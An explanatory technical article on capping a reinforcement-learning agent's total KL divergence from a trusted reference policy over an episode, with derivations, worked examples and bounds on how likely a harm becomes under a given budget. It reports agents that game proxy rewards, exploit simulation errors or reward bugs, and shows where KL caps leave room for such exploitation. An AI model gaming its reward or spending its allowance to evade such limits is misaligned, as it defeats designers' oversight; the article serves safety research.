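# Limiting an agent by its total KL divergence from a reference policy over an episode

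## What it means to give an agent a KL budget for an episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Designers can rarely specify a reward that captures everything they want, so the agent optimizes a proxy reward that only approximates it. A capable optimizer tends to find the places where the approximation fails. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, collect examples, including a simulated humanoid that learned a bizarre gait when researchers wanted it to walk, agents that scored well by exploiting errors in a simulation, and systems that raised click-through on social media while affecting people in ways nobody had sought. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) start from the same problem in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, observing that reinforcement learners can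 reach high reward through strategies that are both new and unintended.

One remedy is to keep the agent close to a policy whose behaviour people already know. This gives up the policies with the highest reward. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they suspect that maximizing an imperfect reward extremely well is a bad sign.

An episode KL budget limits how far an agent can depart from a known policy over an episode. At every step, designers compare the agent's action probabilities with those of the known policy, using a measure called KL divergence, and they cap the sum across the episode.

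### Policies and trajectories

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) sets out in its standard form. At each step, the agent picks an action in the current state, and the environment draws the next state with probabilities that depend on both. A policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the full sequence of what the agent observed and did in it. For a language model in conversation, the state is the dialogue so far and the action is the next reply or, at a finer grain, the next token.

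Designers measure the agent's divergence from the reference policy, which is often a pretrained model. The trusted policy is one they consider safe, such as that of human demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues call demonstrators "trusted" if they reliably avoid the particular outcomes that worry the designers, even if they aren't wise or good at the task. Designers can't know a human's exact action probabilities, so the reference is often a model trained to imitate the trusted policy.

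### What a nat buys

Write π for the agent's policy and π₀ for the reference policy. For a single choice among actions a, the KL divergence of the agent from the reference is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The KL divergence is the log of the ratio between the probability of what the agent does under its own policy and under the reference policy, averaged over what the agent does. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of e, about 2.72.

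Suppose the reference gives some action probability 0.01 and the agent always takes it. The KL divergence at that step has only one nonzero term, log(1/0.01) = log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the agent instead takes the action half of the time and keeps the other actions in the same proportions as the reference, the divergence is about 1.6 nats. Forcing the outcome of what the reference treats as a fair coin flip uses log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows two forced one-in-a-hundred actions, with a little left over, or fourteen forced coin flips.

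An agent with a budget of 10 nats can do in every episode something the reference policy does only once in e¹⁰ (about 22,000) episodes, as long as the outcome depends only on the agent's own choices. How tight this limit is depends on what the reference policy does that rarely.

### Why the steps add up

So far this describes how much of the KL budget one choice uses. An episode has many choices, and designers can add up these amounts because of a property of KL divergence called the chain rule. Two steps are enough to show it.

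The episode starts in state s₁ with probability p(s₁). The agent picks a₁, the environment moves to s₂ with probability p(s₂ | s₁, a₁), and the agent picks a₂. Under the agent, the whole trajectory τ has probability

P(τ) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂)

Under the reference, the probability P₀(τ) has the same form, with π₀ in place of π. The factors written p are identical, because both policies act in the same environment. Dividing one probability by the other cancels them, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

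log( P(τ) / P₀(τ) ) = log( π(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁) ) + log( π(a₂ | s₂) / π₀(a₂ | s₂) )

Now average over the trajectories the agent produces. Averaging the a₁ term over the agent's choice of a₁ gives the KL divergence at s₁. For the a₂ term, hold s₂ fixed and average over a₂, which gives the KL divergence at s₂, then average over the states s₂ that the agent reaches. Writing E for an average over the agent's own episodes,

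KL(P ‖ P₀) = E[ KL at s₁ + KL at s₂ ]

The same argument applies to longer episodes. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives the result for systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, and *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives it for policies in general. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves it for conversations, where the environment includes the user. Only the chatbot's own words count toward its budget, however strange the user's replies are.

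In an invented example, a delivery robot starts at a fork. The reference policy takes the road with probability 0.9 and the alley with probability 0.1, while the agent takes each half of the time, which adds 0.51 nats of KL divergence. A gate closes the alley in 20% of episodes. When the agent takes the alley and the gate is open, it always cuts through a private garden. The reference does this one time in a hundred, so the choice adds 4.61 nats. Everywhere else the agent copies the reference and adds nothing. The agent meets the open gate in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of its episodes, so the total is 0.51 + 0.4 × 4.61 = 2.35 nats.

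The gate affects how often the agent faces the high-KL choice, but adds no KL itself. The total also depends on whether we weight by the agent's visits or the reference policy's. The reference policy reaches the open gate in only 8% of episodes, so weighting by its visits would give 0.88 nats for the same behaviour.

The total does not account for the consequences of actions. If the reference gives a harmless action and a ruinous one the same probability of 0.01, choosing either uses the same amount of the budget. The agent can also use its budget at any point in the episode. Cohen and colleagues point out that the divergence over a whole episode equals the divergence up to some moment plus the expected divergence afterwards, so an agent that copies the reference early on keeps its budget for later.

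### The budget as a constraint

Limits on accumulated cost have a standard home in the constrained MDP. It adds to the ordinary MDP a cost for each action in each state, together with a budget, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. Typical costs are fuel or near-collisions. An episode KL budget puts the per-step divergence in the place of the cost. With r̂ for the proxy reward and B for the budget, the problem is

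maximize E[ Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ) ) ] ≤ B

The fit is close but not perfect. Fuel has a price per action that someone can write down before training starts. The KL cost depends on the policy itself: the same action in the same state is free if the agent takes it as often as the reference does, and expensive if the agent always takes it. (Trust-region methods also cap a KL divergence, but they measure it from the agent's own current policy at each training update.)

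A KL budget may conflict with a limit on an ordinary safety cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (2023) caps the divergence between whole-trajectory distributions and requires trajectories to stay within a cost limit. The nearest distribution that always stays within the limit is the reference distribution with the violating trajectories removed. If only 10% of reference episodes stay within the limit, that distribution has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the reference, and the problem has no solution if the KL budget is smaller.

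The formula constrains an average over episodes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in constrained MDPs generally, a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes the same problem for language-model agents, where the user cares whether their own request stayed within its limit.

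### Counting what an episode has spent

People use the phrase "the KL of an episode" for quantities that can differ a good deal. The delivery robot shows how much.

| Trajectory | Probability under the agent | Probability under the reference | Sum of per-step KL (nats) | Realized log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.51 | −0.59 |
| Alley, gate closed | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1.61 |
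| Alley, gate open, garden | 0.40 | 0.0008 | 5.12 | 6.21 |
| Average over the agent's episodes | | | 2.35 | 2.35 |

(The reference has one more trajectory, the open alley without the garden, which the agent never follows.)

The formula above constrains the expected sum of per-step KL, which is a single number for the whole policy. Here it is 2.35, so the robot is within its budget of B = 3. Yet in four episodes out of ten, its per-step divergences add up to 5.12, and the trajectory it follows in those episodes is 500 times more likely under its policy than under the reference.

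A stricter budget can cap the sum along each trajectory. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) does this to stop a language model from reproducing copyrighted text. The reference is a smaller model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed writing. Before sampling each token, the method computes the exact divergence between the distribution it will sample from and the reference's, keeps it within the allowance available at that point, and adds it to a running total. Any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. The sum therefore cannot exceed the total budget in any generation, so the expected sum cannot exceed it either.

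An agent with a KL budget for an episode needs to know how much of the budget is left, as well as its current state. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives a small example, with ordinary costs rather than KL, in which the right action in a state depends on the remaining budget, so a policy based only on the state cannot always choose it.

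Even with a cap on the sum of per-step KL divergences along every trajectory, the realized log ratio, log(P(τ)/P₀(τ)) for the trajectory that occurred, can exceed the cap. Suppose an agent raises an action's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. The step uses only 0.14 nats of the budget, since the agent takes the action only one time in ten. When it does, the realized log ratio for that step is 2.3 nats, because the action was ten times as likely as under the reference. Capping the realized log ratio on every trajectory gives a worst-case limit on the probability ratio, the kind of limit that quantilizers (agents that sample from the best fraction of a base distribution) obey by construction.

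In their experiments with a language model, Cohen and colleagues track the budget using realized log ratios. After each token, they subtract from the remaining budget the log of the agent's probability for that token divided by the reference's. This log can be negative, so the remaining budget can also increase. The robot would gain 0.59 nats if it happened to take the road.

Distinguishing these quantities also matters when measuring the divergence between language models. The exact divergence is a sum over infinitely many possible strings, so researchers estimate it from samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) show in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that averaging realized log ratios gives an estimate that is correct on average but has high variance, and is sometimes negative even though the divergence cannot be. They instead add up the exact per-step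 divergences along each sampled string, which gives an estimate with the same mean and a variance that is never larger. For the robot, this reduces the variance of a one-episode estimate from 10.3 to 5.1.

Cohen and colleagues use another version in their theorems, which averages over the agent's actions but takes the worst case over the observations the environment might supply. The robot's total would then be 2.81 nats, because the calculation treats the gate as always open. A budget defined this way holds whatever the environment does, which is useful when nobody knows the environment's probabilities.

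### Why the direction matters

KL(π ‖ π₀) generally differs from KL(π₀ ‖ π), and only a finite budget on the first, the one used so far, prevents the agent from taking actions the reference never takes. If the reference gives an action probability zero and the agent gives it any positive probability, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, so the divergence exceeds any finite budget. By the chain rule, this also holds for whole trajectories, except those the agent never reaches.

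The reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), offers no such protection. If the agent puts half of its probability on an action the reference never takes and halves the probability of everything else, this divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69 nats. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) addresses the same choice of direction in selecting one planned trajectory close to a learned distribution with several peaks. Minimizing the divergence of the choice from the learned distribution penalizes plans in regions where that distribution has low density. Minimizing the reverse divergence would push the filter to cover every peak, which makes little sense when it has to choose one plan.

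Cohen and colleagues also compare KL with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A cap of 0.01 on that distance lets an agent move 1% of its probability onto any trajectory, including one that is impossible under the reference. They prove that, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy, an agent under such a cap raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy reward, which are the actions the limit was supposed to discourage.

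Adding behaviour that is rare under the reference uses much more KL, though, than dropping it. Suppose the reference performs some safety check in 10% of episodes. An agent that never performs it, but otherwise keeps the reference's proportions, uses log(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats. So a budget that rules out most novel behaviour may do very little to preserve good behaviour that the reference shows only occasionally.

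Exact zeros are also rare in practice. Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so whether an agent can force an outcome depends on the size of its budget. Forcing an outcome to which the reference gives one chance in a billion takes 20.7 nats of KL divergence. This amount depends on the probability under the reference policy rather than the trusted one. A model that imitates careful people may still give a little probability to things those people would never do, and an agent with a large enough finite budget can then do them.

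## Theory: finding the best policy within the budget

An ordinary constrained MDP is a linear problem when a policy is described by its occupancy measure, which gives the probability μₜ(s, a) that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. Expected total reward is the reward of each action times this probability, summed over all states, actions and steps. Expected fuel use has the same form. The constraints that define a valid occupancy measure are also linear, since they only require the probability of being in a state to equal the total probability of the ways of reaching it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) therefore treats the problem as maximizing a linear function over a polytope (a region with flat sides), and *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) solves it by linear programming.

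With a KL budget, the cost of an action depends on how often the agent takes it. In terms of the occupancy measure, the expected KL divergence at step t is

Σₛ,ₐ μₜ(s, a) log( μₜ(s, a) / ( μₜ(s) π₀(a | s) ) )

where μₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. The occupancy measure now appears inside the logarithm, so the cost is no longer linear.

### Why a price per nat exists

The cost is still convex, which is nearly as good. If an agent tosses a coin before the episode to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure and fuel use are the averages of those of the two policies. Its KL cost is at most the average and often less. For example, if the reference turns left or right with equal probability, an agent that always turns left uses 0.69 nats, and so does one that always turns right. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them behaves exactly like the reference,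 so it uses 0 nats.

Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the KL term is convex for decision problems that run indefinitely and can return to the same states. They show that the gap between this term and its tangent at any point is an average of KL divergences. That average is never negative, so the term never falls below its tangents, which makes it convex. Every local optimum of the problem is therefore also a global one.

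Replacing the constraint with a penalty also requires Slater's condition, which says that some policy must stay strictly below the limit. This can fail for constraints on other quantities, and researchers often assume it holds, as Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) do in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. With a KL budget, the reference policy itself meets the condition, because it uses zero nats, which is below any positive budget. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *ARES* for a language model whose divergence from a frozen reference they cap over whole responses. There is therefore a Lagrange multiplier λ for which subtracting λ from the agent's reward per nat of KL leads it to choose the same policy as an agent with a budget of B.

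The best policy also uses the whole budget, unless the agent can reach the highest possible reward with less. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for ordinary costs. If a policy fell short of that reward and left some budget unused, the agent could mix in a little of the policy that would be best without the limit, and so gain reward while staying within the budget. The same proof works for KL, because a mixture's KL is never more than the weighted average of the KLs of the policies in it. Designers should therefore expect a capable agent to use all B nats.

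### Solving the penalized problem

For a given λ, the agent maximizes

E[ Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ) − λ Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ) ) ]

The full Lagrangian also contains λB, which doesn't depend on the policy. Start with the last step. In state s, the agent picks probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σₐ π(a) r̂(s, a) − λ Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a | s) )

Let Z be the average of exp(r̂(s, a)/λ) over the reference's actions, and let π*(a) = π₀(a | s) exp(r̂(s, a)/λ) / Z, which is a proper set of probabilities because Z makes them sum to one. Solving that definition for r̂ and substituting turns the expression into

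λ log Z − λ KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is at most zero, and it reaches zero when π equals π*. So the best policy at the last step is π*, and the value of the state, after subtracting the KL penalty, is λ log Z.

One step earlier the same argument applies, except that an action now also earns the value of the state it leads to. Write Qₜ(s, a) for the immediate reward plus the average of Vₜ₊₁ over the next states. Then

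Vₜ(s) = λ log Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp( Qₜ(s, a) / λ )

πₜ(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp( ( Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s) ) / λ )

The first line is the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with a logarithm of an average of exponentials. As λ grows, V approaches the average of Q under the reference, and the agent's policy approaches the reference. As λ shrinks to zero, V approaches the maximum of Q over the actions the reference sometimes takes. The second line gives the policy, which is the reference reweighted by exponentiated value. Neu and colleagues derive equations of the same form for long-run average reward and say their conclusions also hold for episodes.

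In this respect a KL budget is easier to handle than a fuel budget, because each positive penalty weight λ gives exactly one best action distribution in every state the agent reaches, and so determines the whole policy. An ordinary constrained MDP may have no deterministic optimal policy, although one always exists when fuel use is penalized in the reward instead. At the right penalty weight, several policies are equally good, and the weight alone doesn't determine how to randomize among them. Yu and colleagues also point out that an agent that always takes the highest-value action may break the constraint.

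All this assumes that V can be computed for every state. Nobody can do that for a language model, so training has to follow estimated gradients. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out that one term in the gradient of the total KL can be very noisy when estimated from samples. The term arises because the model's choices determine which partial texts it reaches, so changing the model also changes the texts over which the KL is averaged. The paper's method replaces the KL penalty with an easier surrogate.

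### Where the agent uses its budget

Suppose an episode has ten identical steps, and at each one the reference policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, so its expected total reward is 1.0. The agent has a KL budget of 1 nat for the whole episode.

If the agent spreads its one-nat budget evenly over the ten steps, each step gets 0.1 nats, which is enough to raise the probability of reward from 0.1 to 0.257. The expected total reward is then about 2.6. If it uses the whole nat on one step, the probability rises to 0.689 on that step and stays at 0.1 on the other nine, for an expected total of about 1.6.

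Spreading KL across steps works better because small deviations use very little of it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that for a small budget the possible shift in log probabilities grows with the square root of the budget, so the first hundredth of a nat at a step achieves far more than the last. In the one-step plan, a little more KL on the favoured step would increase reward at a rate of 0.33 per nat, while the first sliver of KL on an untouched step would increase it at a practically unlimited rate. The agent should keep moving KL between steps until the rate is the same at every step. That common rate is λ, which is 0.88 for the even split.

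*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) poses the same kind of allocation problem for language models that generate text by gradual denoising. For small interventions, it approximates each step's KL divergence as quadratic in the intervention's strength and the gain as linear. If the coefficients at step t are cₜ for the divergence and sₜ for the gain, the best strength is proportional to sₜ/cₜ, so identical steps get the same strength.

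In a variant of the example, earning the reward at the first step also moves the agent to a state where each of the nine later steps gives a reward of 1, whatever the agent does. If the agent doesn't earn the first reward, the episode continues as before.

| How the agent uses 1 nat | Ten identical steps | First action can open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (reference policy) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
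| Evenly over the steps where it can still gain | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| All on the first step | 1.6 | 7.2 |

Using the budget early is now much better. The soft Bellman equation gives the exact optimum, which uses 0.98 nats on the first step and keeps an average of 0.02 for the episodes in which the door stays shut. The first step gets most of the budget because its two outcomes differ by about 9 units of value, compared with 1 at later steps, or 0 once the door is open.

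The approximation in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures* gives a rule of thumb for how much KL the best policy uses in a state. When the reweighting is mild, this is about Var(Q)/(2λ²), where Var(Q) is the variance of the action values under the reference. An optimal agent therefore stays close to the reference where the choice of action hardly matters and departs from it where the choice matters a lot. If the proxy reward is wrong about one of those important choices, the agent uses a large part of its budget on that mistake.

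Going through the door uses little of the budget partly because the budget measures how the agent's choices differ from the reference's, not where those choices lead. Neu and colleagues also analyse a different penalty, the KL divergence between the two policies' joint distributions over states and actions. That divergence stays positive as long as the agent is in states the reference rarely visits, even if it copies the reference's behaviour there. Summed over the ten steps, this penalty would count the single nat at the door about ten times.

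### Penalty or constraint

In practice, many designers fix λ instead of a KL budget. Each λ corresponds to a budget that depends on the reward. For a fixed reward, the agent uses less KL as λ increases. In the example with ten identical steps, an agent with λ = 0.88 uses 1 nat if each reward is worth 1, 5.5 nats if each is worth 2, and 0.19 nats if each is worth 0.5. Under a fixed budget of 1 nat, rescaling the rewards changes λ but not the policy.

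For safety, a budget differs most from a fixed penalty when the proxy reward contains an error. Suppose a bug gives a reward of 100 for an action that the reference takes once in a billion episodes. Taking the action with certainty uses 20.7 nats, and at λ = 0.88 the penalty for that is about 18 units of reward, so an agent with a fixed penalty will almost always exploit the bug. An agent with a budget of 1 nat can exploit it in about 6% of episodes at most. This limit stays the same even if the bug gives a reward of a million, but 6% is still far too often if the action is dangerous.

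When training simulated robots for *Trust-PCL*, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) found that the right λ differed between environments and changed during training, because a better policy collects different rewards. Their method lets the user set a KL budget and calculates λ from it. It is a trust-region method, so the reference is a lagged copy of the agent rather than a trusted policy. In a deterministic environment, the best policy for a given λ gives each trajectory the reference's probability times exp(R/λ), divided by a constant, where R is the trajectory's total reward. Episodes sampled from the reference are therefore enough to estimate how much KL the best policy would use at any λ, and a simple search finds the λ that matches the budget.

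Nachum and colleagues report that this calculation worked well in their experiments, even though the experiments did not meet all of its assumptions. But a KL estimate made by reweighting N sampled episodes can't exceed log N, no matter how small λ becomes, so the 100 episodes they used can't calibrate a budget above 4.6 nats. A larger budget requires many more samples or a controller that adjusts λ during training based on the measured KL.

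A total budget also has to suit the episode's length. Nachum and colleagues scale theirs with the average length of recent episodes, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) caps the KL of a text at a fixed amount times its length. Both choices make the budget closer to a per-step average, so an agent with longer episodes can depart further from the reference overall.

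### Randomness the agent cannot control

The idea of paying for KL has an older form in control theory, which Todorov introduced in 2007. The agent there doesn't choose actions. It directly chooses the probabilities of the next state, and pays the KL divergence between these and the "free" probabilities that hold when it does nothing. With λ = 1 and a reward U(x) for being in state x, the soft Bellman equation becomes

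V(x) = U(x) + log Σₓ′ P₀(x, x′) exp( V(x′) )

Set z(x) = exp(V(x)) and exponentiate both sides:

z(x) = exp( U(x) ) Σₓ′ P₀(x, x′) z(x′)

This equation is linear in z, so standard matrix methods solve it. For long-run average reward, the solution is an eigenvector. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* shows that optimizing the policy, the state transitions or the distribution over whole trajectories is equivalent in this setting. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same approach to model how people and animals plan. It begins with mazes, where each action leads to one known state, so choosing an action is the same as choosing the next state.

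Outside mazes, an agent may not be able to choose its next state directly. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, give the example of a car climbing a hill in wind and rain. The linear solution reweights every transition by exponentiated value, including those that depend on the weather, so the driver could follow it only by controlling the weather.

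Their correction splits the state into a part the agent controls and a part nature determines. Nature's probabilities stay fixed. The agent's part is still the reference distribution reweighted by exponentiated value, but the value is first averaged over nature's possible outcomes. The derivation above already has this form because Q averages over next states before exponentiation.

Averaging over outcomes before exponentiating, rather than after, can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose one action is worth 3 for certain, while another is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Averaging first values the gamble at 1, so the agent takes the certain 3. Exponentiating first, with λ = 1, values the gamble at log(0.1 · e¹⁰ + 0.9), or about 7.7, so the agent gambles. The second value is too high because it treats the agent as able to use KL to raise its chance of winning,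 when that chance is fixed by the environment.

Bušić and Meyn no longer have the linear equation, but they can solve the problem for a whole range of reward weights in a single run by following a differential equation that starts from the reference policy. Their reward weight corresponds to 1/λ, so the run shows how reward trades off against KL, and a designer can read off the λ for a given budget. The run took less than an hour on a laptop for a problem with more than 1,000 states.

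The same difficulty appears in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, where the agent learns only from recorded data. Its KL cap on whole trajectories mainly keeps the plan where the data are reliable, while the budget that users can change in real time applies to the safety cost. When some distribution meets both limits, the best one drops the unsafe trajectories and reweights the rest by exp(αR), where α corresponds to 1/λ. The agent then samples a trajectory from this distribution and takes its first action. This is exactly optimal in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the reweighting also favours trajectories that were merely lucky. The paper acknowledges that the plan may trade some accuracy about the environment for a higher expected reward. The KL cap limits this optimism, but the optimism uses up part of the KL allowed.

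### A cap that moves during training

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) uses a constraint similar to an episode KL budget. It starts from a constrained MDP with an ordinary safety cost and adds a cap on the discounted sum of per-step divergences from a baseline policy. The baseline may come from a teacher or from demonstrations. Each update first takes a step towards higher reward, then moves the policy back to within the allowed distance of the baseline, and finally moves it to the nearest policy that meets the safety constraint.

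The cap changes during training because the baseline may itself be unsafe, in which case staying near it can conflict with the safety constraint. Yang and colleagues therefore start with a small cap and raise it whenever the safety cost has gone up or the reward has gone down since the last update. Across their control tasks, the method averaged 40% more reward than earlier safe-learning algorithms, with a tenth of the constraint violations. A version with a fixed cap either broke the safety constraint or earned less. These results show that staying near a flawed baseline can speed up learning, but not that a KL cap keeps an agent safe, since the method raises the cap when it conflicts with the other goals and uses a separate cost to define safety.

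Discounting weakens such a cap further in long episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a nat of KL divergence at step 500 counts as less than a hundredth of a nat, so an agent can copy the baseline for a while and then do almost anything. Yu and colleagues note that, in general, a limit on discounted cost need not limit the long-run average cost.

### When the remaining budget is part of the state

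Under a cap on expected KL, the agent doesn't need to track how much KL it has used. The multiplier λ is the same throughout the episode, and the policy depends only on the state and the step. But individual episodes can exceed the cap, as the delivery robot's did. In the door example the excess is small, since the best policy uses 1.04 nats when the door stays shut, but it can be far larger in rare situations. If the agent reaches some state in only 1% of its episodes, it can always take an action there that the reference policy would take one time in a billion, and this adds only 0.2 nats to the average.

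A cap that holds in every episode rules this out, and then the agent does have to know what is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, show how to handle this for ordinary costs. They add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the full budget, and after each step

zₜ₊₁ = ( zₜ − cost of step t ) / γ

where dividing by the discount factor γ keeps the units consistent, and without discounting γ is 1. Once z falls below zero, the agent suffers an infinite penalty. The result is an MDP without a constraint, which obeys a Bellman equation on the larger state, and its best policy depends on both s and z. In practice the penalty is a large finite number, so training only approximates the guarantee. If designers vary the starting budget during training, a single policy learns to act under a whole range of budgets. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar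 budget variable to work out which states are still safe with a given amount left.

With KL the construction needs a small change, because the cost of a step depends on the probabilities the agent chooses and not on the action that it happens to draw. The thing it chooses has to be the whole distribution π. Without discounting, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s, z) = max over π with KL( π ‖ π₀ ) ≤ z of Σₐ π(a) ( r̂(s, a) + E[ V( s′, z − KL( π ‖ π₀ ) ) ] )

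The best π is still a reweighted version of the reference policy, but the penalty per nat now varies with the state and with z. An agent that has used most of its budget faces a higher penalty if good opportunities remain. The agent can check the KL of a step before it draws an action, as *Anchored Decoding* does, whereas a car's fuel use is known only after the manoeuvre. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well training went. In the door example, the stricter cap lowers the best expected reward only from 7.22 to about 7.19.

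The reduction in Sootla and colleagues also relies on costs never being negative, which ensures that an agent that goes over its budget stays over it. Per-step KL is never negative, but realized log ratios can be, so if they are used as the costs, an agent can go over its budget in the middle of an episode and be back within it at the end.

The penalty for overspending determines what kind of limit the agent faces. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state both when it must stay nonnegative with probability one and when it must be nonnegative only on average. Yu and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with one that grows at a bounded rate as violations accumulate. They avoid the usual alternative, adjusting λ during learning, because it keeps changing the reward that the agent plans for, which makes it harder to prove that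 learning converges quickly. Including the accumulated violation in the state keeps the reward function fixed, and they can then prove that the total violation over T steps grows roughly as √T. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but the agent may still exceed the limit during any particular stretch.

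## Theory: how much harm a budget of a given size permits

Suppose the reference policy is exactly the trusted one, and designers worry about a particular harm, such as the agent deleting a customer's database. Under the reference policy, this happens in an episode with probability p, the base risk. How likely can the harm become when the agent has a budget of B nats and an imperfect proxy reward?

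Cohen and colleagues write that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the reference policy, a KL limit keeps it "very unlikely". This is true only for very small budgets. If the base risk is one in a million, a budget of one nat allows the agent to cause the harm in about 9.5% of its episodes.

### From a whole episode to one event

Let h be the probability that an episode run by the agent ends in the harm. Every trajectory is either harmful or harmless, so we can apply the chain rule as if nature first revealed which kind of trajectory occurred and then which one it was:

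KL(P ‖ P₀) = kl(h ‖ p) + h · KL(among harmful trajectories) + (1 − h) · KL(among harmless trajectories)

where kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins,

kl(h ‖ p) = h log( h / p ) + (1 − h) log( (1 − h) / (1 − p) )

The last two terms of the first equation compare how the agent and the reference distribute their probability within each group. Neither can be negative, so dropping them gives

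kl(h ‖ p) ≤ KL(P ‖ P₀) ≤ B

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, under which replacing a detailed outcome with a summary of it never increases a KL divergence. Here the summary of an episode is one bit recording whether the harm occurred. The bound holds however many steps the agent takes to reach the harm. To cover several harms, designers can count any of them as "the harm" and let p be the probability that at least one occurs.

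### What a given budget allows

No formula gives h directly from B and p, but a computer can find it easily. The table shows the highest harm probability that satisfies the bound.

| Base risk | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats | 20 nats | Nats at which harm can be certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 8.1% | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.82% | 3.7% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 6.9 |
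| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% | 76% | 100% | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.079% | 0.68% | 5.9% | 27% | 52% | 97% | 20.7 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.052% | 0.47% | 4.3% | 20% | 39% | 74% | 27.6 |

The percentages are high because KL divergence is an average over what the agent does. An agent that always causes the one-in-a-million harm uses 13.8 nats, while one that causes it in 9.5% of episodes uses 1 nat. The harmful episodes contribute 0.095 × log(95,000), or about 1.09 nats, and the others contribute −0.09 because harmless trajectories are slightly less likely than under the reference.

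A rough version of the bound is h ≤ (B + log 2) / log(1/p), which gives 12% for 1 nat and 77% for 10 nats at a base risk of one in a million. The permitted harm grows roughly in proportion to the budget but falls slowly as the base risk falls, because it depends on the logarithm of that risk. Making the reference policy a million times safer, from one in a million to one in a trillion, only about halves the harm that 1 nat permits. Designers also don't need to know the base risk precisely. If it is one in 100,000 rather than one in a million, the exact bound for 1 nat rises from 9.5% to 12%.

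Keeping the probability of harm below one in a thousand requires a budget of 0.0059 nats when the base risk is one in a million, 0.013 nats when it is one in a billion, and 0.020 nats when it is one in a trillion. These budgets are tiny for a whole episode. With 0.0059 nats, an agent can raise the probability of one side of a fair coin flip from 50% to about 55%, and must then copy the reference everywhere else. Even a risk of one in a thousand may be too high for an agent that runs often, since a thousand independent episodes at that risk have a 63% chance of at least one harm.

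### A policy that reaches the bound

The bound is tight if some policy satisfies it with equality, which requires the two dropped terms to be zero. The agent must therefore keep the reference's proportions within each group and change only the groups' total probabilities:

P(τ) = P₀(τ) · h/p if τ is harmful, and P₀(τ) · (1 − h)/(1 − p) if it is not

In a deterministic environment, an agent can produce this distribution one action at a time. Let p(s) be the probability that the reference, continuing from state s, ends in harm (assuming that the state records whatever matters for this). Define

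w(s) = (h/p) · p(s) + ( (1 − h)/(1 − p) ) · ( 1 − p(s) )

and let the agent choose action a, which leads to state s′, with probability π₀(a | s) · w(s′)/w(s). Multiplying these ratios along a trajectory cancels every intermediate w and leaves the factor h/p or (1 − h)/(1 − p). For a language model writing a text on its own, where each action simply appends a token, the table therefore gives exactly what the budget allows.

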